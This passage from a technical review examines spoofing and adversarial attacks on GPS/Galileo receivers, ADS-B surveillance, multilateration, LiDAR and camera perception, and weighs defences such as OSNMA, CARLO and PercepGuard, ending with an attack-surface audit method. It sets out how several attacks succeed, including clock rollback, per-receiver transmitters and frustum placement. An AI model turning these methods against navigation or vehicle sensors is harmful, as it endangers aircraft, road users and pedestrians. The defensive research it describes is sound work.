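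An attack on a perception model would also be much harder to spot from outside. One GPS spoofer can affect hundreds of aircraft, and those aircraft broadcast their false positions publicly. A laser aimed at a car may affect only that car, which doesn't broadcast what its sensors detect. If the car's own records contain only the list of detected objects, a pedestrian hidden by a laser looks the same in them as one the model missed by mistake.

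Raw sensor data could help an investigator distinguish an attack from an ordinary detection error. Some laser attacks, for example, leave scattered LiDAR points that an ordinary error wouldn't. Unless manufacturers keep this data after a failure and let investigators examine it, a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no one has tried an attack.

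## Tests of defences at a single layer

GPS spoofing already affects civil aircraft and ships, so receivers need ways to reject false signals. Many defences work within one layer, by authenticating a satellite's message, checking where a broadcast came from, or training a perception model to tolerate altered inputs. Most stop simple attacks, but several fail against an attacker who plans for them.

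### Authenticating satellite messages

Galileo, the European satellite positioning system, authenticates the data in its civil signal through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, which records driving times. Standards for civil aviation receivers are also starting to include OSNMA, according to the Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*.

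A satellite broadcasts its navigation data along with a short tag, calculated from the data and a secret key:

tag = first 40 bits of MAC(key, data)

where MAC is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The satellite discloses the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver then recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it stored. A forger who doesn't yet have the key has to guess the tag, with a chance of one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

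The keys form a chain in which Kᵢ = hash(Kᵢ₊₁). A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so a receiver can check each new key against the earlier ones, while an attacker can't work out the next key.

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags for the period it belonged to. The receiver therefore has to know roughly what time it is so that it can reject any signal whose time differs from its own clock by more than a limit, typically 30 seconds. Receivers often get the time from the internet or an attached computer without authenticating it. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks in which the researchers set the receiver's clock back and then transmitted old or forged signals that matched the false time.

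One commercial receiver did not authenticate a recording more than 30 seconds old when its clock was left unchanged. When its clock was set back, it accepted a recording from 150 seconds earlier and measured a difference of only 0.061 seconds between the signal and the receiver's clock. A second commercial receiver accepted signals more than two days old, as well as forged signals for four positions the researchers chose, with dates as far back as August 2023. Two software receivers accepted forged signals on two frequencies at once.

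The attack used only keys that Galileo had already disclosed, so it did not break the cryptography. The attacker needs access to the victim's time source and a transmitter nearby. At the strongest setting, the forgery worked in every trial up to 4 m away and in none at 7 m or more, although Wang and colleagues expect better equipment to extend the range. They recommend authenticated network time and rejecting implausible backward jumps in time. A tighter time limit would also help, but it requires a better clock. A clock that drifts by half a second a day reaches a 15-second limit after 30 days without correction.

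OSNMA also leaves the signal's arrival time unprotected, so an attacker can shift the position the receiver calculates without changing the authentic message. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned remedy, the Signal Authentication Service. Satellites will transmit an encrypted code on another frequency. The receiver records short pieces of this code and later uses a key disclosed through OSNMA to check that they were genuine and arrived when expected. An attacker can't generate the code in advance, but could perhaps still relay the real signals on both frequencies with the same delay.

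The Galileo Signal Authentication Service isn't available yet. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the code on all but three satellites.

### Checking the direction and strength of satellite signals

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer imitates them all from one antenna. A receiver with two antennas can measure the difference. If the antennas are a distance d apart, a signal arriving at an angle θ from straight ahead reaches one slightly before the other, which shifts its phase by

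phase difference = 360° × d × sin θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength, 19 cm for the main civil GPS signal. With the antennas 9.5 cm apart, a satellite at 30 degrees produces a difference of 90 degrees, and one straight ahead produces none. Twelve real satellites should produce a range of values, whereas twelve imitations from one antenna all produce the same value.

An attacker can defeat this check by transmitting from several directions. *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Soleimani and Soleimani, 2025) describes spoofing from multiple synchronised antennas as particularly hard to detect. The check still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to place and coordinate more equipment.

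Antennas that sense direction are expensive, so Li, Villa and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect GPS spoofing in *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025). They reasoned that when an aircraft banks, its antenna turns towards some satellites and away from others, so some signals get stronger and others weaker. They laid an ordinary receiver flat, then tilted it 45 degrees to each side, and recorded signal strength for a minute in each position.

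Under the open sky, a satellite's signal strength typically varied by a factor of 2.5 to 4 between positions, while the false signals varied by only 12 to 41%. But the researchers sent the false signals to the receiver through a cable, inside a shielded enclosure. The strength of a signal in a cable doesn't depend on which way the antenna points, so the set-up practically guaranteed a small variation. Over the air, tilting the antenna could change the strength of all the false signals considerably, so the useful test would be whether they all change together.

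Li and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and their data suggest it could be high. One version of their detector uses the satellites' positions to predict which signals should steadily strengthen or weaken. It predicted a trend for 15 satellites, but the study lists only nine as showing the predicted trend. If the other six didn't, a detector that raises an alarm at any mismatch would have classified genuine signals as spoofed.

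### Comparing reports from many ground receivers

A real aircraft's ADS-B broadcast usually reaches many receivers on the ground. In *Trust the Crowd* (2021), Jansen, Niu and colleagues used the pattern of which receivers pick up a message to check its reported position. They divided European airspace into squares about 10 km wide and trained a model on 132,883,464 messages that 729 receivers in the OpenSky network had recorded in one day.

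A single missing report means little, because receivers normally miss 10% to 75% of messages. Repeated misses are more informative. If a receiver usually picks up half the messages from a square and its misses are independent, the chance of it missing ten in a row is one in 1,024.

The researchers simulated GPS spoofing by turning 1,000 recorded flight paths away from their true course. The table shows the results when the system averaged its scores over ten minutes. The last column is calculated for an aircraft flying at 900 km/h.

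| Change of course | Attacks detected | Median delay | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 76% | 38 minutes | 10 km |
| 2 degrees | 91% | 25 minutes | 13 km |
| 5 degrees | 96% | 15 minutes | 20 km |
| 10 degrees | 98% | 11 minutes | 29 km |
| 45 degrees | 99% | 7 minutes | 83 km |

The system is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset afterwards than to warning a pilot. It reacted much faster to forged ADS-B messages, because the pattern of receivers changed as soon as the forgery began.

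Jansen and colleagues report no false alarms in 1,000 flights without an attack, but they set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among those same flights. If later flights resemble these, each has a one in 1,001 chance of scoring below the threshold and raising a false alarm. With 30,000 flights a day, that would mean about 30 false alarms a day.

The check also needs at least three honest receivers covering the same area, which the network had across 63% of the area studied. It relies on the receivers' locations staying secret. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could target receivers individually might imitate a realistic pattern.

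A system with one receiver, such as SkyScan, can't make this comparison. In *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ying, Mazer and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise forged messages from small features of the radio signal. It detected 99.34% of forgeries and raised false alarms on 0.43% of genuine messages. But the researchers recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the forged ones in a chamber that absorbs radio reflections. The model may have partly learned to tell the two places apart, so these figures could overstate how well it would work against a forger outdoors.

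### Locating the transmitter from arrival times

Receivers with precise clocks can calculate where a message came from. If an aircraft is at distance Rᵢ from one receiver and Rⱼ from another, the arrival times differ by

tᵢ − tⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / c

where c is the speed of light. An aircraft 30 km from one receiver and 60 km from another produces a difference of 100 microseconds. Each difference limits the aircraft to a curved surface, and four receivers provide enough surfaces to fix its position in three dimensions. This method, called multilateration, exposes a forger who uses a single transmitter, because the arrival times point to the transmitter instead of the false aircraft.

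Aircraft multilateration is known to be vulnerable to an attacker who has a separate transmitter for each receiver and delays each copy of the message to fit a false position. Before 2025, researchers had shown this only in laboratories, on non-commercial systems. Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*, tested the attack on two commercial systems, with nine receivers at five sites. They put the transmitters in shielded boxes connected to the receivers so that nothing reached real air traffic.

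The earlier attack failed on both systems because it forged only ADS-B messages. One system ignored ADS-B when calculating positions and used an older type of message that aircraft send in reply to radar. The other needed those replies to pick up a new aircraft. Adding the missing message types made false aircraft appear on both systems, in less than five seconds on the first. About 80% of the calculated positions on the first system and about 90% on the second were within 200 m of the intended position.

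The first system tolerated far more error than the second. It still produced positions when some copies were 75 microseconds late, which corresponds to 22 km. The second, which compares its result with the position in the ADS-B message, flagged the aircraft at 1.5 microseconds, or 450 m. Stricter checking forces the attacker to be more precise, but the synchronised transmitters were precise enough to pass.

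Diverting a real aircraft's track was harder because the real messages kept arriving. The displayed aircraft jumped between two paths or drifted towards their average, which an operator could notice.

The attack costs roughly $1,500 per targeted receiver, and the attacker needs a clear path to each one. The experiment used shielded boxes, so it didn't test whether each receiver would pick up only its own transmitter outdoors. Senn and colleagues consider this easy to achieve because the receivers are usually far apart. Both manufacturers confirmed that they couldn't distinguish the false messages by arrival time. One plans to compare the positions it calculates with those in ADS-B messages, but the attack had already passed that check on the other system. The second manufacturer found other differences in the radio signal, which may be a better basis for a defence.

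### Sensors that stop transmitting to expose a false echo

LiDAR, radar and other active sensors emit a signal and measure what returns. In PyCRA, a defence from 2015, the sensor briefly stops emitting at a random time. Genuine echoes should stop too, so any signal the sensor still receives is false. The defence assumes that an attacker takes some time to notice the pause and stop transmitting.

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), an extended version of the work, reports accurate detection in case studies on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and on eavesdropping on radio tags. It recommends physical challenge-response authentication for active sensors in general, but the case studies don't include LiDAR or radar.

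Three months later, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, argued that an attacker could bypass the defence. The only secret in PyCRA, according to *Sampling Race*, is when the emitted signal changes. The sensor measures at intervals, and an attacker with faster electronics can notice the silence and stop before the next measurement. Suppose the silence starts at a random point between measurements. If the attacker reacts in time r and the sensor measures every T seconds, each silence exposes the attack with probability

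r / T

If a sensor measures every 10 microseconds and an attacker reacts in 1 microsecond, the chance of detecting the attack during one silence is 10%. Over twenty silences, the chance of at least one detection would rise to 88%, but only to 18% if the attacker reacts in 0.1 microseconds. A faster sensor would make detection more likely again, until the attacker bought faster equipment too.

The extended version, which came out before the objection, proposed a "confusion phase" to slow the attacker's detection of the silence. Shin and colleagues concluded that no defence at the time was both robust and general.

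Another difficulty for LiDAR is that genuine echoes can keep arriving after the last pulse. Light takes 667 nanoseconds to reach an object 100 m away and return, so an attacker's signal that stops within that time looks like an echo from a distant object.

Newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their laser pulses without having to pause them. A random shift of up to one microsecond spreads an attacker's false points over 150 m, but it doesn't stop the rapid pulses that Sato and colleagues used to hide real objects.

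### Hardening the perception model

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly. For each training example x with correct label y, the training program searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. It chooses the model's weights θ to

minimise the average of the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

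where f is the model, L measures its error and ε limits how much each pixel may change. The model gains resistance to the changes inside that limit, and may gain little against others.

Many physical attacks far exceed ε, the limit on how much each input value can change. Suppose ε is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In Man and colleagues' projector attack, the camera's automatic exposure dimmed the scene to about 43% of its normal brightness. A pixel with a value of 200 would fall to 86, a change about 14 times the limit. A limit of this kind can't describe a laser attack that adds or removes LiDAR points, because the attack changes the number of points.

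A designer can train on simulated physical attacks instead. The training program searches over the settings p that an attacker's equipment could produce, and uses the resulting sensor reading, S(world, p), in place of x + δ. This exposes the model to the kind of changes that physical attacks cause, but only for attacks that the designer has thought of and simulated accurately. It also can't restore missing information. If a laser has removed every trace of a pedestrian from a LiDAR scan, the model receives the same input as it would for an empty road.

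Input filtering is meant to remove an attacker's alterations before the data reaches the model. A median filter, for example, can replace each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. This removes an isolated bright pixel, but a projected pattern that fills five or more of the nine can survive.

A LiDAR filter might discard clusters with too few points. The number of points an object returns falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a pedestrian who returns 200 points at 10 m returns about eight at 50 m. A filter that requires 20 points would remove a sparse false object, but also the real pedestrian at 50 m.

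An adaptive attacker can include the filter in the optimisation and search for a pattern that still works after filtering. If the filter works in abrupt steps, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, as Cao and colleagues did when they designed their traffic cone. Testing a newly filtered model against old attacks is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to new ones.

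### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters one camera frame in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of altered frames but also raises an alarm on 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 frames, the expected numbers are

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
false alarms = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

or about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames take 56 minutes, so the car would get a false alarm every 3.3 seconds. To reduce the ratio to one false alarm for each true one, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

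The same problem affects the radio detector for ADS-B. At a false alarm rate of 0.43%, it would flag about 571,000 genuine messages in the day of European traffic that Jansen and colleagues used. If one message in 100,000 were forged, the detector would raise about 430 false alarms for each forged message it caught.

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate on the camera frames in the example. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues report about 99% accuracy at identifying GPS jamming, but that figure depends on the mix of signals in the test data.

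Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If errors in different frames were independent, three clean frames would all trigger alarms only once in a million times, and the detector would still catch 97% of attacks that lasted three frames. In practice, low sun or a dirty lens can cause errors in many consecutive frames, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for several alarms also delays detection, as Jansen and colleagues' results show.

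The ratio of true to false alarms improves where attacks are common. If an attacker altered 10% of frames, the same detector would raise 11 true alarms for each false one. A GPS check that is a nuisance in airspace where spoofing is rare could therefore be useful near a known spoofing zone.

The response to an alarm also matters. Logging a suspicious frame does little harm, but braking for one every few seconds would be dangerous. An attacker might also trigger alarms on purpose. Senn and colleagues found that false ADS-B positions from a single transmitter made one system stop marking a real aircraft as verified, even though it still calculated the aircraft's true position.

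### Attacks that pass a correct check

Some attacks succeed even when a defence does its own job perfectly, because they change something that the defence doesn't examine.

| Defence | What a successful check establishes | Attack that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Galileo produced the message | Changing when the signal arrives |
| Direction-sensing antenna | The satellite signals come from different directions | Altering the camera's position in SkyScan's settings file |
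| Receiver comparison or multilateration | The message came from near the reported position | A real aircraft broadcasting a false identity |
| Challenge-response | The echo depends on the sensor's own signal | An object shaped so that the model misses it |
| Adversarial training | The model tolerates the changes used in training | A wrong label on an unaltered training picture |

Adding more of these defences doesn't necessarily help. A SkyScan kit could verify its own GPS signals and every aircraft's position, and still photograph empty sky because someone had turned the tripod. Each radio check would pass, and the altered-image detector would not flag the photograph because it is genuine. To find the error, the system would have to compare the photograph with the aircraft's broadcast position.

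## Tests of defences that check one layer against another

A photograph of empty sky is evidence that SkyScan has gone wrong, even if every radio check has passed. Defences of this kind use one part of a system to predict what another part should report. If source a implies that source b should read h(a), the check raises an alarm when

|b − h(a)| > τ

where τ is the tolerance. An attacker who falsifies b must then falsify a to match, or keep the error below τ. Designers can't set τ to zero, because working sensors also disagree slightly.

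### Comparing a position with a picture of the ground

A drone that photographs the ground can check whether it is where GPS places it. *DeepSIM* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) does this by retrieving the satellite image of the reported position and comparing it with the drone's current photograph. The same neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and it is trained to make the lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones. A large difference during a flight suggests that the drone is somewhere else.

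*DeepSIM* uses a dataset of 967 image pairs, and its best model detected spoofing with a success rate of about 95% in less than 100 milliseconds. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *skoltechsim-spoofingdetection*, describe training images with artificial snow, fog and cloud, a separate set of photographs from England for testing the model on unfamiliar terrain, and a version that runs on a Raspberry Pi.

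An attack detection rate doesn't give the false alarm rate. If the model also rejected 5% of genuine pairs and the drone checked once a second, it would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

Small position errors are harder to detect because the two pictures still overlap. If a drone's photograph covers 140 m of ground and its reported position is 14 m off, the photograph would still show 90% of the expected scene. An attacker could also choose a false position over similar-looking fields or open water.

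A drone can instead compare its movement between video frames with the movement GPS reports, which requires no satellite images. *VISAS* (2022) describes a spoofing detector that analyses the drone's video stream, and tests it in simulation and in the real world. But small errors can add up when the drone checks only movement. If the check tolerates a false speed of 0.2 metres per second, an attacker can shift the reported position by 12 metres in one minute and 120 metres in ten. Comparing the position with a satellite image limits the total error.

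Attackers can keep their false inputs within such tolerances. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) attacked a drone's learned navigation system using only false positions that the autopilot's spoofing detection would accept, and the attack still worked.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a way to detect gradual attacks by monitoring a drone's learned controller. The controller assigns each possible action a Q-value, an estimate of how well the flight will go if the drone takes that action. A statistical program checks these values for a sudden change in pattern. It detected slow-drift attacks early, while detectors that used only sensor readings missed them. A real obstacle can also change the Q-values abruptly, so the false alarm rate in busy surroundings matters as much as the speed of detection.

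### Checking whether laser beams pass through a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* presents a defence called CARLO, which relies on the fact that a real car blocks most of the LiDAR beams that hit it. When a false car is made of a few dozen points, most beams pass through the space it appears to occupy and hit the road or a wall behind.

CARLO's faster test calculates, for each box that the detector reports,

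g = points behind the box / all points in the direction of the box

If a real car returns 240 points and ten beams pass through its windows and hit something beyond, g is 4%. If a false car has 60 points and 180 beams hit the road behind it, g is 75%. A slower test divides the box into 25 cm cells and counts the cells that beams crossed without hitting anything. This separates real cars from false ones more clearly but takes about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO uses it only when the first test is inconclusive. Together, the two tests take an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

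The researchers added false cars 5 to 8 m ahead of the LiDAR in scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of road recordings. They counted an attack as successful if the detector confidently reported a car there. CARLO reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks on three detectors from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. Retraining one of the detectors on scenes with false cars reduced the success rate of a 60-point attack only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and made the detector much worse at finding the cars that were hardest to see.

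At least 99.5% of the objects CARLO rejected were false, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away. But every test scene contained added false cars, so this percentage would be much lower on ordinary roads. By these figures, with one false car per scene, CARLO could wrongly reject up to one real car in about 210 scenes, or one every 21 seconds at ten scans a second.

The study also included an adaptive attack designed to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but it could only transform the whole pattern of false points at once, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence would stop a more flexible attacker.

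Hallyburton and colleagues later evaded CARLO with their frustum attack, which places false points behind a real car. The real car blocks the beams, so few pass through the false car. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks that fooled a detector still worked with CARLO running, depending on the detector.

Another defence, ShadowCatcher, checks whether an object casts the right kind of shadow in the LiDAR data. In tests with four camera-LiDAR fusion programs, 58% to 91% of the attacks still worked, and ShadowCatcher wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. A car that ignored this many real objects would be more dangerous than one with no defence.

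CARLO can also help an attacker hide an object. In their 2022 laser experiments, Cao and colleagues found that CARLO didn't stop their removal attack and caused additional missed detections. When the laser removes most of a pedestrian's points, the few that remain can resemble a sparse false object, and CARLO discards those too.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

A sticker or a screen can make a camera's detector label a car as a person, but the object still moves at the speed of a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a defence based on this inconsistency. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of an object's bounding box in each frame to a small neural network, which classifies the object from these numbers alone. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

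On real driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly raised an alarm for 5% of genuine objects. It needs only about five frames, which covered about a second of movement because the test videos had five frames a second. At 30 frames a second, five frames would take 0.17 seconds and show much less movement, so they might be less informative.

The researchers digitally added patterns to the videos to make the detector label cars as people. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the attacks designed without knowledge of it. The table shows the results for adaptive attacks, which also altered the bounding boxes to resemble those of a person. In the tests on simulated videos, PercepGuard also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object.

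| What the attacker can alter | Videos | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of 20 × 20 pixels | Real | 98.7% |
| A patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Real | 85.7% |
| Everything in the picture except the sky | Real | 42.4% |
| A patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Simulated | 99.4% |
| The patch and the LiDAR's speed reading | Simulated | 97.9% |
| The patch and the car's own speed reading | Simulated | 85.3% |
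| The patch and both speed readings | Simulated | 72.7% |

Knowing the car's speed appears to help because a real person doesn't stay in front of a car travelling at 40 mph. But the real and simulated videos differ in other ways, so the speed readings may not explain the whole improvement. The false alarm rate on simulated videos was also higher, at about 8%, so the 99% detection rate and the 5% false alarm rate in the paper's abstract come from different tests.

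For the road tests, the team drove behind a vehicle with a 40-inch screen on its back, or shone a projector at it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the screen showed a picture of a person while both vehicles moved at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

This version of PercepGuard had learned only from simulated videos. In a separate test, a version trained that way raised false alarms on 17% of genuine objects in real videos. The high detection rate on the road may therefore partly reflect a tendency to raise alarms.

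*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks an object's parts as well as its overall movement. It reconstructs the parts of each object, compares them with the detector's results, and checks that they move consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.29%. Adaptive attacks needed alterations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking, which makes them harder to carry out but not impossible.

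Both defences check a detected object's label or track, so they have nothing to check if an attack keeps the object from being detected.

### When two sensors disagree

A roadside mirror can redirect a LiDAR's beams, making it report an object that isn't there or miss a real one. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes checking the LiDAR's detections with a thermal camera, since a phantom gives off no heat of its own. This should work well for pedestrians, but a car parked overnight may be no warmer than the road.

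It also proposes software that continuously compares LiDAR detections with those from a camera or radar. A simple version would be dangerous because a camera can miss a real obstacle in the dark, and the software would then discard the LiDAR's detection of it as a phantom.

A better check would consider how likely the camera is to miss a real object in the current conditions. Suppose that, before checking the camera, the system gives a LiDAR detection a 90% chance of being real. The camera detects 95% of real obstacles by day and 30% at night, and reports a non-existent one 1% of the time. If the camera detects nothing, the odds that the obstacle is real change from 9 to 1 to

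by day: 9 × 0.05 / 0.99 = 0.45, or a 31% chance
at night: 9 × 0.70 / 0.99 = 6.4, or an 86% chance

The same disagreement is strong evidence of a phantom by day but weak evidence at night. These rates are assumptions, and a designer would have to measure them in rain, glare and fog as well. An attacker who can dazzle the camera could also make the system treat the camera's failure to detect an object as uninformative.

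Comparing two sensors doesn't help if both report the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted false objects at matching positions in the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 KITTI scenes. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases. Like the earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, this one simulated the sensors' output, so it can't show how often an attacker could produce two matching signals on the road.

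Few defences are designed for this problem. In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues identify a research gap in defences that account for consistency between sensors. They recommend designing defences around the fusion software, but don't test one. The thermal camera and the comparison software are promising, but there is much less evidence for them than for CARLO or PercepGuard.

### Proving where data came from

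A sensor can sign its data so that later software can detect changes. The sensor contains a secret key and calculates

signature = Sign(secret key, hash(data, time, counter))

for each picture or reading. Software with the matching public key can check that the data came from that sensor and that nobody has altered them since. The time and counter reveal old data that an attacker has replayed. Trusted hardware, such as a chip designed to keep the key from leaving it, makes the key difficult to copy even if an attacker takes over the main computer.

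Signing would make SkyScan's unprotected message broker much less dangerous, because each program could reject false positions or pictures from anyone without a key.

But a correctly signed reading can still be false, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen pointed out. If SkyScan's radio receiver signed its readings, it would also sign an accurate record of a forged broadcast. If aircraft signed their ADS-B messages, an attacker would need an aircraft's key to forge its identity, but an aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver would still sign a false position.

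Signatures and consistency checks protect against different attackers. Man and colleagues assume that PercepGuard runs on trusted hardware and software, and they exclude attackers with access to the car's internal network. Such an attacker could change the speed readings or switch off the alarm. Signing the readings would make them harder to change, and trusted hardware could help prevent the attacker from switching off the alarm.

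### Slowing down when the sources disagree

A check is useful only if the system responds sensibly to an alarm. Feng and colleagues recommend runtime monitors, which are separate programs that watch a system while it operates and can restrict what it does. They also suggest introducing faults on purpose, then measuring how often the system recovers and how long it takes.

A monitor doesn't have to identify which sensor is wrong. Suppose the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera reports an empty road. The car can wait for more data as long as it could still stop before reaching the obstacle. At 50 km/h, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 16 m, ignoring reaction time. If the disputed obstacle is 40 m away, the car has 1.7 seconds before it must brake, enough for about 17 LiDAR scans. Slowing down gently would give it longer. At 100 km/h the stopping distance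 is 64 m, so the car would have to brake immediately. This rule doesn't help if the attacker has hidden the obstacle from both sensors.

A system that stops whenever its sensors disagree is also easy to disrupt. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, the attack fooled both 1% of the time but would fool exactly one 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Blinding one camera may be enough to cause a disagreement, so the attacker doesn't need to create a convincing object or know how the fusion software works. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash.

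A graded response reduces what the attacker gains. The monitor could increase the distance to the car ahead after a brief disagreement, lower the speed if the disagreement continued, and stop the car only when waiting longer would be unsafe. Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to understand the situation. A drone that rejects its GPS readings may not be able to hover accurately without another source of position. The fallback therefore also needs testing under attack, and the tests should count needless stops as well as collisions.

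### Checking SkyScan's labels

An aircraft-labelling system can respond more simply by discarding the picture. Three checks could catch many of SkyScan's false labels, although the results below are predicted from its design rather than measured.

The simplest check is whether the picture contains an aircraft. This check removes pictures of empty sky, whatever the cause. The aircraft's place in the frame can also help distinguish a turned tripod from a false camera position, because only a false position shifts nearby aircraft more than distant ones.

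The next check is whether the aircraft looks the right size. Its length in pixels, seen from the side, should be

length in pixels = F × L / R

where L is its real length, R is its distance and F depends on the camera. For a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 6-degree field of view, F is about 18,300. At 10 km, a Boeing 737-800 (39.5 m) should be 72 pixels long, an Airbus A321 (44.5 m) 81 pixels and a light aircraft (8 m) 15 pixels. The check would easily catch a light aircraft with an airliner's identity. It probably couldn't distinguish the 737 from an Airbus A320 (37.6 m), which would be 69 pixels long.

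Aircraft also look shorter from an angle, which a forger could use to explain a wrong size. An A321 turned 27 degrees from side-on would look about as long as a side-on 737, ignoring the wings. A forger who labels a side-on 737 as an A321 could therefore broadcast a heading 27 degrees off. But the forged positions would then have to follow that heading. At 250 metres per second, they would diverge from the real aircraft's positions so quickly that the real aircraft would leave the frame within 20 seconds. Checking several pictures over time is therefore a much stronger defence than checking one.

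The third check is whether an independent source confirms the aircraft's position and identity. A distant ADS-B receiver may pick up the real aircraft but not the forger's weaker signal, which would expose the forgery. But if a real aircraft's GPS receiver is spoofed, every ADS-B receiver gets the same false position. Exposing that error requires a measurement, such as arrival times at several receivers or a radar echo. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) describes a surveillance design that combines radar with ADS-B and warns when one doesn't support the other, but it tests tracking software in simulation, not the accuracy of this warning.

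| Check | False position for the kit | Forged ADS-B message | Spoofed GPS on a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an aircraft in the frame? | Yes, unless another aircraft is in view | Only if the forged position is in empty sky | Yes, unless another aircraft is in view |
| Is it the right size? | Only if another aircraft of the wrong size is in view | Only if the false identity or distance implies a different size | Only if another aircraft of the wrong size is in view |
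| Does an independent source agree? | No, because the aircraft's reported position is true | Usually, unless the forger also deceives that source | Only if the source measures the position itself |

The independent source matters most against poisoning, because a forged identity attached to a real aircraft of similar size passes the other two checks. Senn and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker with a transmitter for each receiver could still defeat a comparison of arrival times.

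False alarms do much less harm here than on the road. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of good pictures, independently of the others, the three together would still keep 86% of them (0.95³). But the rejected pictures may not be a random sample. Small or distant aircraft are harder to detect and measure, so the checks could remove many pictures of them from the dataset.

An attacker could exploit this by forging conflicting messages whenever a particular type of aircraft flew past. The checks would discard those pictures as suspicious, and the classifier would learn little about that type. Counting the rejected pictures for each reported type would help operators notice the gap, and they could then review those pictures by eye.

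## Reviews and standards: how auditors map an attack surface

Comparing a photograph with its radio label helps only if someone has noticed that an outsider can forge the label. Auditors look for weaknesses like this by mapping the attack surface. They list what enters a system, work out what each part relies on, and test the routes that could do the most harm. Published methods differ in detail, but their main steps fit one sequence:

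1. Fix the use case and the boundary of the system.
2. List the components and the data that flow between them.
3. Note what each component relies on.
4. Name the possible attackers and the access each would need.
5. Choose paths through the system and test them.
6. Rate the likelihood and harm of each attack.
7. Report the results, including what nobody tested.

### A worked example

Suppose a power company inspects its pylons with a drone. A camera photographs the insulators, a GPS receiver logs the drone's position and the time, and a classifier picks out photographs that show a crack. Software matches each photograph to a position by time, and the company sends a crew to the nearest pylon. A pilot steers by eye, so a false GPS signal can send the crew to the wrong pylon but can't crash the drone. If the company later let the drone steer by GPS, the same signal could cause a crash, and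 the auditors would have to reassess the risk.

Shostack + Associates' *GPS Attacks* (2026), an advisory from a security consultancy, recommends starting with a quick sketch, often of four to eight components joined by lines. The sketch for the drone needs only four:

| Component | What it relies on | Who could exploit this | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | An unaltered scene | Someone who can reach the pylon | Photograph insulators with covered or painted-on cracks |
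| GPS receiver | Unauthenticated satellite signals | Someone with a transmitter in range, including a distant military spoofer | Send false signals through a cable |
| Matching software | Agreement between the camera's clock and the GPS log | Someone who can change either clock | Shift one clock by 30 seconds |
| Classifier | Genuine pictures and correct training labels | Someone who supplies the labels | Compare its results with engineers' own inspections |

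Auditors can easily overlook the software that matches photographs to pylons, because it is neither a sensor nor a learned model. If the pylons are 300 metres apart and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, a clock error of 30 seconds assigns each photograph to a neighbouring pylon. The crew then inspects an undamaged pylon and misses the damaged one, even though the photograph is sharp, the drone's recorded position is accurate and the classifier correctly reports a crack.

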